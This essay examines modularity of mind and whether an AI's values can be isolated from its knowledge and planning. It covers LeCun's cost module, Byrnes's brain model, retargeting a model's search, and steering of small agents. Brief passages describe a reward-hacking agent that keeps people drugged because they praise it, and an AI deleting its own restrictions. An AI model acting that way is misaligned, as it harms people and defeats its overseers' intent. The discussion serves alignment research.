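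Critics dispute even this part of the theory. Hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, so experience must affect how people see it. But experience may only tune the visual system in childhood, and the system could still be closed to an adult's beliefs. Speech is harder for Fodor to explain. When a cough replaces the first sound of "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Other apparent effects of belief on perception have turned out to be effects on judgement. People who have thrown a heavy ball at a target estimate that the target is further away than people who have thrown a light one do, but the difference disappears when researchers ask them to report only how far away it looks. Perception is probably encapsulated to a large extent, though less completely than Fodor claimed.

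### Fodor's argument about belief

Fodor called the systems that form beliefs and make decisions *central systems*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument that they are not modular in roughly these steps:

1. Central systems form beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out such a process.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot form beliefs.
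5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

A process is *isotropic* if anything the person knows may bear on the question, even facts that seem unrelated to it. For example, Darwin's theory needed a great deal of time, so when nineteenth-century physicists calculated that the Sun was fairly young, this counted against the theory. Anyone who had listed the subjects relevant to evolution in advance and left out the physics of stars would have missed this evidence.

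A process is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on the person's beliefs as a whole. Suppose a reliable neighbour reports seeing a fox in the garden, and on another day reports seeing a ghost. The testimony is equally good, but accepting the ghost would mean revising many other beliefs. How much revision a claim requires depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes, so it is not stored in any one place.

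The third premise is close to true by definition, because a system can't weigh everything a person knows if it can't access most of that knowledge. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to deny either that forming beliefs involves weighing everything a person knows or that modules must be encapsulated.

In *Moderately massive modularity*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers criticises Fodor's use of the history of science as an analogy for individual thought. Scientists work for years, argue with colleagues and keep written records, so a scientific community can bring remote facts together in a way that one person thinking for a few seconds cannot. The criticism is fair, but Fodor's argument only requires that a belief from almost any subject could change an ordinary person's mind, which seems hard to deny. It doesn't require people to survey all their beliefs.

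The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny give the example of Max, whose confederate says that he withdrew money from their London bank today. Max might suspect a lie because it is a public holiday in London, the whole city had a blackout, or someone saw the confederate in New York at lunchtime. Currie and Sterelny conclude that no encapsulated module could be responsible for judging what other people think.

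Carruthers replies that a module for understanding other minds might do only a small part of this work. It would contain the principles that a false statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false, and that people usually know what they have done recently. These would imply that the confederate is lying if he did not withdraw the money. Another system would infer from the fact that the banks were closed that he did not withdraw it, and the module would then conclude that he lied. The module could take any fact as an input and still use only its own few principles to process it.

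This shows that an encapsulated module could take part in an open-ended judgement, but not that modules could make the whole judgement, because most of the difficulty lies in realising that a public holiday matters. Carruthers accepts that something has to pass questions and answers between the systems. A non-modular executive might do this, or general principles of relevance might do it without one, but neither suggestion explains how a person finds the relevant fact.

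### Modules without strict encapsulation

Defenders of *massive modularity* hold that the mind is modular throughout, including the parts that reason and plan. They mostly use a weaker definition of a module than Fodor's. Carruthers distinguishes two kinds of encapsulation. A system with *narrow-scope* encapsulation can use no outside information while it works, which is what Fodor meant. A system with *wide-scope* encapsulation can use only some outside information. For instance, it might consult memories of people but not of places. Fodor's argument rules out belief-forming modules with narrow-scope encapsulation but leaves wide-scope ones possible.

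Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), go further and define modules by functional specialisation alone. A search engine is highly specialised, though it has access to the whole internet. They argue that a module might likewise have access to much of what a person knows but process only information in a certain form. They think it makes no sense to call a system simply encapsulated or unencapsulated, because it may be closed to one kind of information and open to another.

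Disgust may be an example of an encapsulated system beyond perception. In an experiment by Rozin and colleagues, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Some critics object that people would eat it for a small payment, so their disgust must respond to reasons. But Barrett and Kurzban point out that nobody would need to pay them if knowing it was fudge had removed the disgust. The payment affects what people decide to do, while the disgust itself seems unaffected by what they know. This is some evidence that disgust is encapsulated, and disgust is often said to influence moral judgement.

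The weaker definition makes massive modularity easier to defend but less interesting, since nearly everyone agrees that different parts of the mind do different jobs. Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides had misunderstood each other, because one used "module" to mean specialisation and the other used it to mean encapsulation. Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders also require a module to have a restricted subject matter, so the two sides really do disagree about how much of the mind consists of such parts.

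### The arguments from design and tractability

Carruthers's argument from design starts from the premise that evolution builds complex organisms through many small changes. If every part depended on every other, a change that improved one function would usually damage several others. Complex organisms therefore need parts that can change separately, and the mind, as a complex biological system, probably has such parts too.

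But organisms are not always built this way. Evolution can't easily change the number of lungs a person has without changing other traits, because the same genes and growth processes also make the rest of the body symmetrical. Growth also seems to link the sizes of different brain areas, so selection for one mental ability may alter others. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind may not be the best design, and that even if it were, that would not show that it evolved.

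The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, choose mates and avoid being cheated, and that specialised systems would have solved these problems faster and more reliably than a general one. But a general system can also use specialised knowledge. A few all-purpose reasoning processes with a large store of facts and methods might do just as well, so the argument gives no strong reason to prefer many separate systems.

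The argument from *computational tractability* concerns what a brain can calculate in the time available. Checking a new belief by going through every combination of true and false for only 50 existing beliefs would involve 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is over a quadrillion. People have far more than 50 beliefs and often make up their minds within seconds. Carruthers concludes that mental processes must use only a limited part of what a person knows, so the mind must consist of systems with at least wide-scope encapsulation.

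This argument has a gap, because a mental process could have access to every belief but use only a few, by following a rule of thumb about where to look and when to stop. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), Carruthers accepts that research on such rules undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers usually understand it. He keeps the thesis by revising what "module" means. Even if the argument did establish wide-scope encapsulation, a system could be closed to some information without having a function of its own.

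People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which is hard to explain if the mind has many independent modules. Defenders of modularity answer that modules may share parts, so one good part could improve several abilities. This is possible, but modules that share many parts are harder to damage or study separately. Villena suggested in 2023 that massive modularity is more useful for generating hypotheses than for describing the mind's structure. This seems about right, given how weak the general arguments are.

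### What sends a case to the right module?

If the mind has specialised modules for reasoning, something has to send each one the right cases. Fodor thought this *input problem* refuted massive modularity. Suppose one module deals only with triangles and another only with squares. Something must first tell the triangles from the squares, and because it has to handle both, it is more general than either module. If several specialised sorters share this job, something must distribute the shapes among them, and it must in turn be more general than the sorters.

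In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005), Clark Barrett answers with an analogy from biochemistry. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecule in a common pool, and nothing directs each one to the right enzyme. An enzyme acts on any molecule that fits its binding site and returns the product to the pool, where another enzyme may use it. Mental modules could select their inputs from a shared pool in the same way. They could also tag an item to change how other modules treat it, so those modules' processing could depend on context. Our senses already work without a sorter, since light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but each organ responds to only one of them.

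Barrett's enzyme model shows that a system of specialists doesn't need a central sorter. Such a system works best when its inputs have a recognisable form, and Barrett and Kurzban say that modules select information by its form and do not understand its meaning. This is a serious limitation for moral judgement. A man who takes a coat from a restaurant may be stealing it or collecting his own, and the two scenes look identical. Before a module for detecting theft could recognise its input, some other process would have to work out who owned the coat, and almost any fact might help with that.

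Modules also need some way to combine their results, because people easily have thoughts that cross subjects. Carruthers proposes that language combines them. One module might represent an object as in the corner to the right of the long wall, and another might represent it as near the red wall. The language system could join these into a single sentence, and when the person silently repeats the sentence, every module can use it as an input. Carruthers calls his theory only "moderately" massively modular, since it accepts that conscious thought can range over any subject. It is doubtful that language could integrate everything a person thinks about.

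### Brain areas with several jobs

Brain imaging has made it harder to believe that each function has its own place in the brain. The fusiform face area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to recognising faces, also responds when people look at cars or birds. Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also helps people recognise others' actions and imagine movements. According to the theory of *neural reuse*, such overlap is normal, because circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose later serve other purposes.

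This counts strongly against *anatomical* modules, each with its own region of brain tissue. It is much weaker evidence against *functional* modules, as the psychologist Michael Anderson, a leading proponent of neural reuse, accepts. A calculator and a calendar can run on the same circuits of a computer chip, yet neither has access to the other's data, and an engineer could remove one without affecting the other. Similarly, in Saha and colleagues' small networks, two tasks could be separable even when many of the same neurons contributed to both.

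The philosopher John Zerilli thinks that neural reuse is a bigger threat. In his view, the units that brain damage can separate are small and have little in common with the modules that psychologists describe, such as one for language. Both views could be right, because a function might be distinct in what it computes even if neither injury nor surgery could separate it from the rest of the brain. Its independence would then be little help to anyone who wanted to physically remove or repair it.

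### What selective damage can prove

Before brain imaging became common, much of the evidence for modules came from patients. Some lose the ability to recognise faces or perceive motion but otherwise see well, and others lose complex grammar. Carruthers also cites developmental conditions. Autistic children may have normal intelligence but difficulty understanding what other people think, whereas children with Williams syndrome are often socially and verbally precocious but have severe difficulty with spatial problems. This looks like a double dissociation between understanding people and understanding objects.

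These cases show that the two abilities do not depend on exactly the same things, but not that either depends on a dedicated module. Autism often involves differences in sensory processing and planning too, so the social difficulty may not be a separate deficit. In developmental conditions, the brain has also grown differently from the beginning, so these cases may not show what would happen if one part of a typical brain stopped working.

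The inference can fail even when the damage is sudden and the deficit is clean. For example, two pathways might both help people read all words, but to different degrees. Concrete words such as "table" might get 30% of their support from the first pathway and 70% from the second, while abstract words such as "justice" get 70% from the first and 30% from the second. If performance matches the remaining support, destroying the first pathway would leave concrete words at 70% and abstract words at 30%, and destroying the second would reverse the figures. A researcher who tested one patient of each kind would find a double dissociation, even though neither pathway is a module for concrete or abstract words.

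The psychologist David Plaut demonstrated something like this in 1995 with a simulated neural network that had learned to connect written words with meanings. Damage to the direct route from words to meanings impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones. Severe damage to a second route, which refined the network's initial output, could have the opposite effect. Both routes contributed to both kinds of word, but concrete words benefited more from the refinement because they had richer meanings in the simulation.

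A double dissociation is still worth finding because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one task is harder and so any damage impairs it first. It is stronger evidence for a module when the spared function is completely normal and when the same pattern appears in many patients. If both functions are impaired to different degrees, as in the example with two pathways, a shared system explains the result at least as well as separate modules do.

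### Where is morality in the brain?

Early studies of morality in the brain looked for a region dedicated to it. *Where in the brain is morality?* (Young and Dungan, 2012) describes how researchers scanned people while they read moral and non-moral sentences. Some studies compared "We break the law when necessary" with "Stones are made of water". Others tried to match the sentences more closely by comparing a murder with a disgusting act that harmed nobody, such as licking a dirty toilet. The moral sentences repeatedly produced more activity in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, and often in several other regions.

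All these regions turned out to have other functions. Some process emotion, and others help people work out what someone else believes or intends. Researchers had tried to isolate morality by removing emotional and social content from their comparisons, but they kept finding emotional and social processing. Young and Dungan conclude that morality is "virtually everywhere in the brain", while researchers have found no system that serves only morality.

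Greene and Young (2020) reach the same conclusion and compare morality to vehicles. Pedals, sails and nuclear reactors can all move a vehicle, so vehicles share a purpose rather than a mechanism. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, for example, combines different considerations into an overall value, whether a person is choosing food or deciding how many lives to save. Greene and Young suggest that this shared mechanism may explain why people tend to treat the hundredth life saved as worth less than the first, which would make sense for a system that evolved to value food. Liga and colleagues found that the moral judgements of language models also rely on shared mechanisms.

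### Damage that changes moral judgement

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex come closest to having lost a moral module. Their general intelligence is largely intact, but they often make poor life decisions and show little empathy. In one dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people disapprove of pushing him. According to Greene and Young, patients with this damage choose the greater good up to five times as often as other people in difficult dilemmas of this kind. They also judge attempted murder more leniently than accidental harm, while people usually judge the attempt more harshly.

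Two further findings suggest that the damage affects something more general than morality. The patients also do badly in a gambling game with no moral content, apparently because they lack the feelings that warn other people away from bad choices. They often appear normal on conventional tests of moral reasoning, so they can still say what is right, but this knowledge no longer guides their decisions in the ordinary way. When the damage happens early in life, the effects are worse and look more like psychopathy, so the region seems to matter for learning moral behaviour as well as for practising it.

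Damage or interference elsewhere in the brain changes moral judgement in other ways. Young and Dungan report that when magnetic pulses briefly disrupted volunteers' right *temporoparietal junction*, an area towards the back of the brain that helps people think about other minds, the volunteers gave less weight to intentions and judged attempted harm more leniently. In moral dilemmas, people with damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, favour the greater good less often than usual, perhaps because they imagine the scenes differently. Problems with emotion, memory and understanding others each alter moral judgement in a characteristic way, which is easier to explain if moral judgement uses all of these abilities than if it is a single encapsulated module.

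The deficits in psychopathy look more selective. In the studies that Greene and Young review, psychopaths responded normally when they imagined their own pain but had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion, when they imagined someone else's. They responded to threats but less than usual to signs of distress. At least some of them also fail to distinguish moral rules, such as a ban on hitting, from rules that a teacher could cancel, such as a ban on talking out of turn. But psychopaths are also impulsive, and those who do harm impulsively respond unusually strongly to rewards. One leading explanation is that they have difficulty learning to associate harmful actions with bad feelings. This would profoundly disturb their morality even if no moral module had failed.

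The places where damage leads to antisocial behaviour are also scattered. In 2017 Darby and colleagues combined maps of such damage with data on which areas of a healthy brain are active together. The damaged places tended to be linked to the same networks for value and emotion. So damage at any of many points in a network can cause a fairly specific change in behaviour, and finding one of those points does not show where a person's morality is.

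### A moral grammar?

Some researchers think the search for brain regions has missed the specifically moral part. Young (2013) describes a theory in which a "moral faculty" computes moral judgements from information supplied by other systems. Its supporters, including Marc Hauser and John Mikhail, compare it to grammar, because people can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. Similarly, most people who reject pushing the man off the footbridge will accept pulling a switch that diverts the trolley from five people towards one, and many can't explain the difference. According to the theory, they are unconsciously applying a principle, such as that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

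The evidence on damage doesn't refute a faculty of this kind, because emotion and mind-reading, which occur all over the brain, would only supply its inputs. But this also makes the faculty hard to test, since almost any change in moral judgement could come from a change in the inputs. Joshua Greene has another explanation for the trolley cases. He argues that pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction, which usually outweighs the calculation in favour of saving five, while pulling a switch provokes a weaker one. Patients with frontal damage fit this account well, because their emotional reactions are blunted and they approve of pushing more often.

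There would be strong evidence for a moral faculty if someone could no longer tell right from wrong but still had normal emotions and understood other people's intentions. Greene and Young conclude that none of the systems known to shape moral thinking is specifically moral. The moral grammar may still describe the patterns in people's judgements, but there is little sign of a separate mechanism that produces them.

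### The case of catching cheats

A narrower proposal has better experimental support. Cosmides and Tooby argue that people have a module for *social exchange*, which detects anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Most of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. For the rule "if a card has an X on one side, it has a 5 on the other", the right choices are the X and any card showing a number other than 5. People are much better at problems of this form when breaking the rule would mean cheating.

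In Gigerenzer and Hug's version, the rule was that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Testing this rule requires checking the people who have worked for 15 years and the people without a pension. Volunteers who imagined themselves as workers tended to do this. Those who imagined themselves as employers tended to look for people with pensions they hadn't earned, even though such people don't break the rule as stated. The volunteers were evidently looking for whoever might be cheating them, and Barrett and Kurzban count this as evidence of a specialised mechanism. But a general ability to reason about what each side wants might produce the same choices, since an employer has an obvious reason to care about unearned pensions.

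Evidence from brain damage could decide between these explanations. In 2002 Stone and colleagues reported a patient with damage to the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and memory, whose difficulty seemed specific to social exchange. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that such difficulties come with other social impairments. If so, the patient may have lost a broader ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little evidence from brain damage for modules in any kind of higher thought. A cheat detector, if it exists, would cover only a small part of morality. It could detect that someone had taken a benefit unfairly, but it wouldn't help a person decide what to do about the cheat or whether to push a man off a bridge.

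## Can values be separated from knowledge and planning?

Even if the human brain has no separate part for morality, engineers could try to build a machine that keeps its values in one place, and researchers have proposed several such designs. Critics reply that the separation would take substantial resources to maintain, or that the values module could contain very little. The few relevant experiments mostly use small game-playing agents, so both sides rely heavily on argument.

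### Designs with a separate place for values

The simplest design has a world model that predicts the results of each action, a utility function that scores those results, and a planner that looks for the action with the highest expected score:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

Here a is an action and s is a possible outcome. The world model supplies the probability P(s | a), and U is the utility function.

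Suppose a robot waiter can carry soup quickly or slowly. Its world model predicts that hurrying gives a 90% chance of serving the soup hot and a 10% chance of scalding a guest, while going slowly means lukewarm soup. If hot soup is worth 10, lukewarm soup 7 and a scalded guest −50, hurrying scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and going slowly scores 7, so the robot goes slowly. If an engineer changes the score for a scalded guest to 0, hurrying scores 9 and the robot hurries, though its knowledge and planner have not changed.

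In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge calls this design fully factored because an engineer can swap any of the three parts without changing the others. The utility function is a module in both the architectural and functional senses.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more detailed design with six modules (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, 2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort in each predicted state, and the actor looks for actions that minimize this number over time. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which prepares the other modules for each task.

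The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. Engineers write it, and training cannot change it. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but much of what people would call values seems to belong to the critic. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

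It is also unclear what the fixed part should contain. LeCun suggests that an agent could feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) describes one way to build this. People rate how happy the humans in video frames are. Engineers then train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze its weights and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

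The frozen network must then score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes both problems worse because the agent searches for plans that score well, including those the frozen network scores well by mistake. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips because they constantly praise and thank it.

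One reader replied that the cost module would take its input from the world model, not from raw video. Byrnes answered that the world model's internal variables keep changing as it learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed, so the meaning of the module's inputs would shift. Something similar would happen to a safety module in a transformer if developers retrained the earlier layers. Another reader suggested updating the world model very slowly, perhaps only between released versions, so that people could adjust the other parts to match. That might work, but an agent that can barely update its world model loses much of the benefit of learning.

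### Steering and learning in the brain

Byrnes's work on the brain offers a different way to separate values from knowledge and planning. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, Byrnes describes the brain as two interacting systems. The *learning subsystem* learns from experience during a lifetime, a bit like a neural network that starts with random weights. Byrnes estimates that it makes up over 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It holds innate drives such as hunger and the dislike of pain, and its signals help determine which desires the rest of the brain develops.

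This separates the source of a person's values from the values themselves. A person's loyalty to an old friend depends on memories and concepts that only the learning subsystem has. Someone who fully understood the steering subsystem would know what the brain finds rewarding, but would need the person's history to predict what that person had come to care about. Similarly, an AI system's reward function might be short enough to read in an afternoon, while the values it produced were spread through billions of weights. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* still treats designing a suitable reward function as an unsolved problem.

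Byrnes nevertheless thinks that keeping the parts separate helps. If a system has a labelled world model and a labelled value function, engineers know where each is stored, what it does and how training updates it, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside. One of Byrnes's readers objected that the labels could mislead, because the actor and the critic would probably each develop a partial world model. The main world model could also end up doing some of the evaluation unless engineers worked to prevent it. Béna and Goodman's experiments with small networks give some reason to take this objection seriously, since two modules that were separate by design hardly specialised unless there were very few connections between them.

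### Changing what a model searches for

Ordinary language models have no labelled value function. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes finding the equivalent inside a trained model and changing it. The proposal assumes that the model has a concept corresponding to a good target, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the model has developed a *general-purpose search*, a process that can take almost any goal and look for a way to achieve it.

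If both hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then connect them so that the search always aims at the concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. The target would probably be more like a sentence written in the model's internal vocabulary than a single ready-made concept. Researchers might have to repeat the procedure during training to keep a partly formed search from settling on something else. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

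The assumption about search drew the most criticism. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten and pick the best, but then most of the intelligence is in how it generates those ten. If training had tuned that process to the old goal, a model given a new target would only pick the best of ten unsuitable plans.

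Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide to reaching any square. Another commenter offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. It combines a search with specialised rules for judging who is winning. One could easily give the search a new goal, such as collecting as many pawns as possible, but those rules would be little help and Stockfish's tables of solved endgames would be useless.

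People seem to have something like a retargetable search. Wentworth gives the example of a colleague whose tasks over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. But Wentworth concedes that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers. If models do the same, changing the target of their search would leave much of their behaviour unchanged.

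Experiments on small agents partly support this picture. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

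About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of these channels with activity from other mazes. At squares where the paths to the two goals divided, the network's preferred move changed 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to a location the researchers chose. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

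Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but it would be at least as natural to call them beliefs about where the cheese is. If someone changes the address on a shopping list, the shopper goes to the wrong shop but still wants the same groceries. The experiment shows that a small part of the network can redirect its behaviour, but not that this part stores the network's preference for cheese.

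*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea more directly, on a five-million-parameter transformer that plays a simple survival game. Probes could predict what the agent would gather or make next, but probes given only the data underlying the game screen did about as well, and steering with the probes' directions did not change the agent's goals. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent to pursue one goal each, such as hunting cows or making torches, and copied the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original match the retrained copy. An agent that received two sets of weights mostly pursued both goals.

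The conclusion was that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals, so this result supports a values module less than it seems to. There was no sign of a common planner that could take any goal. A model trained on much of the internet may be different, since its training encouraged learning about almost any goal a developer could name.

### Why training may mix them

Millidge argues that the fully factored design is rare because it requires a lot of computation. An agent that plans from scratch at every step must simulate many possible futures. Learning which actions tend to work and repeating them takes much less computation, as when a commuter learns a route and stops looking at the map. The knowledge in such a habit is tied to its goal, so a commuter who changes jobs has to learn a new route. *Model-free* reinforcement learning trains agents in roughly this way, and a policy learned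 for one reward may be useless for another.

Training can also tie the world model to the goal. If a network learns only from its reward, nothing trains it to represent anything that doesn't affect the reward, and changing the goal later can't recover what it never learned. *The Rank-One Corner* (Vakalis, 2026) supports this. A task needs only a few predictive quantities from a world model, and Vakalis finds that the dimensionality of the training objective determines how many of them the model learns to represent. Greater capacity doesn't make up for a narrow objective. Millidge sees complete separation as one extreme of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and thinks neither people nor powerful AI systems are at that extreme.

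This argument is weaker for the knowledge in language models. Language models first learn to predict all kinds of text, which requires facts useful for many goals, and developers train them to be helpful and harmless only afterwards. Their knowledge is therefore probably much less tied to one set of values than that of an agent trained from the start to win a game. The argument still applies to how they act, since nothing in ordinary training requires a model to look up its values and then work out a plan.

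Training may sometimes separate a model's prediction of its own success from its factual knowledge. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they switched off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75% to an average of 20% across four layers, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. They also tested factual recall with the value neurons switched off in one layer, and scores on two sets of questions went from 43% to 46% and from 27% to 24%.

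This resembles LeCun's critic, although nobody designed the model to have one. But "value" here means the chance of success and has nothing to do with ethics. Xu and colleagues also warn that the neurons may overlap with parts of the residual stream that carry unusually large activations, and damage to those parts might impair reasoning in ways unrelated to value.

*Shard theory* predicts a different arrangement, with many values and no central store. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A *shard* is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. If someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Over time this produces a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are around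 and may be inactive when the person is doing a tax return. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, applies the same idea to artificial networks.

The maze network fits this description fairly well, because the cheese influenced its moves more when the cheese was nearby. If large models work similarly, an auditor might find many values, each in its own small part of the model. Finding them all would be hard, though, because the auditor would miss any shard that no test context activates.

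*Value Formation*, an essay on how an agent's goals might develop, takes a middle position. It describes a hypothetical agent that first learns habits tied to particular contexts and only later acquires a general search process, which the habits then steer. Pain can set the problem that the search tries to solve, fear can keep certain plans out of consideration, and a reflex can override the chosen plan. The agent might eventually work out what its habits have in common and combine them into a single goal. On this account, an agent could lack a values module at first and acquire one later, but no experiment has followed a model through such a change.

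### Values that need a world model

Yudkowsky's remark about a "conscience module" in *Ghosts in the Machine* answers people who thought an AI able to edit its own code would simply delete any restrictions its makers had written. He argues that the decision to delete them would have to come from the program itself, because there is no second, selfish AI underneath that the conscience holds back. The remark does not address whether values must be spread through the whole system, though it can sound like another argument that they must be.

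That is a claim about what an AI is, and it doesn't specify where the computations happen. A programmer could keep the code that ranks outcomes in its own file, and that file would still be part of what gives the AI goals. LeCun's design is consistent with this. If an engineer removed the cost module, the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so it would not be left with selfish aims.

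*The AI is the model* (Charlie Steiner, 2019) opens by quoting Yudkowsky's remark and does argue against separation. Steiner had hoped to extract human values as a compact object to plug into an AI. This is difficult because people's wants are defined by concepts, not by particular arrangements of atoms. To represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym, an AI needs concepts of Charlie as someone with desires, of going somewhere and of a gym. Each of these depends on further concepts, so the description of what Charlie wants grows to include most of the world as Charlie understands it.

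In principle, an AI could make the values separate again by translating all this into a utility function that scores every possible history of the universe, but that function would be far too large to build or use. A workable version has to keep the abstract concepts and consult them throughout planning. If engineers also train the whole system together, Steiner expects the parts to adapt to each other and become intertwined. Steiner concludes that, except in special cases, the "human values" object is the entire AI.

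That conclusion doesn't distinguish the knowledge an AI needs to apply human values from whatever makes it act on those values rather than others, and an engineer might want to separate the two. Steiner gives a good reason to think that an AI can't apply human values without most of its knowledge, but it doesn't follow that whatever makes it act on them must be equally large. Similarly, a judge may need to understand medicine, accounting and family life to apply the law, though these subjects aren't part of the law.

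### Could a harm module work without outside information?

Fodor argued that belief can't be encapsulated, because almost any fact may matter to a belief and its support depends on everything else the person believes. The same argument applies to judging harm. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and how long the gas lingers in a closed bathroom. A module that saw only this question would have to treat the following cases alike.

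| What else the conversation contains | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| The user has just mixed two products and is coughing | Tell the user to get out into fresh air and call for help |
| The user is writing a safety leaflet for cleaning staff | Explain the danger and how to ventilate the room |
| The user said earlier that a flatmate deserved to suffer | Withhold the details and respond to the threat |
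| Nothing | Name the products to keep apart and explain why |

The size of the loss depends on how informative the context is. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 people who ask the question mean harm, and that a threatening remark is 100 times as common in their conversations as in other people's. Once a user has made such a remark, the odds of harmful intent are

(5 / 995) × 100 ≈ 0.5

or about one chance in three. Without the remark, the module is stuck at one chance in 200. It can refuse everyone, which fails 995 people in order to stop five, or it can answer everyone, including the five.

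A fixed list of things to check would help the module only up to a point, because nobody could anticipate every relevant detail. A user might claim to work for a laboratory that closed last year, or mention that the flatmate takes a bath at nine every evening. The credibility of a claim also depends on the rest of the conversation. For example, a user who claims to be a toxicologist is more believable if they use technical terms correctly and less believable if they are confused about basic chemistry.

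One reply is that the module could consult the world model. It would then have only the wide-scope encapsulation that Carruthers defends, which lets a system use some outside information while it works. How separate the module remains would depend on how the designer gives it this access.

The world model could send the module a summary, such as "this user probably plans to poison someone, and the answer would help". The module could then be small, since it only has to score the summary. But the world model would already have done the hard part of the judgement. If it misclassifies the user as a novelist, even a module that scores every summary correctly will approve the answer.

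Alternatively, the module could choose its own queries to the world model. But recognising that the bath time matters is as difficult as seeing why a public holiday matters to whether Max's confederate lied about the bank. To choose such queries reliably, the module would need much of the understanding that the world model was supposed to supply.

The designer could also let the module read everything in the world model, so that it never misses anything for lack of access. But the module would then have to understand what it read, and it would start to turn into a second copy of the AI, as Steiner's argument implies.

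Some separation is still possible in the first arrangement. Two people can agree about who is asking, what they intend and how likely the answer is to hurt someone, and still disagree about whether to give it, because one cares more about the user's freedom and the other about the flatmate's safety. This is the difference between P and U in the robot waiter. A designer could keep the weighing of known risks and benefits in a separate part and test it on described cases. That part would hold real values, but good test results would show little about whether the model describes its cases correctly.

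### Pointers and contents

A library catalogue can identify a thousand-page book with a short number, and values in a network might work the same way. A *pointer* is a small item that selects a concept stored elsewhere, and the *content* is everything the network needs to apply that concept. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) makes a similar distinction, noting that retargeting would need either an explicit representation of human values or a pointer to them in the agent's own concepts.

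Picking out a concept could take far less information than the concept itself contains. If a model has about a million concepts, picking out one takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A target made of ten concepts, like the sentence Wentworth imagines, would take about 200 bits, plus the bits needed to specify how they fit together. The content of a concept such as "what the user would want on reflection" might draw on a large share of the model's weights.

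This removes much of the apparent conflict between Wentworth and Steiner. Both could be right about the same model, because Wentworth's method needs a pointer that researchers can find and change, while Steiner's argument is about the content. Persona directions in language models also look more like pointers than content, since they seem to select a character whose dispositions lie elsewhere in the network.

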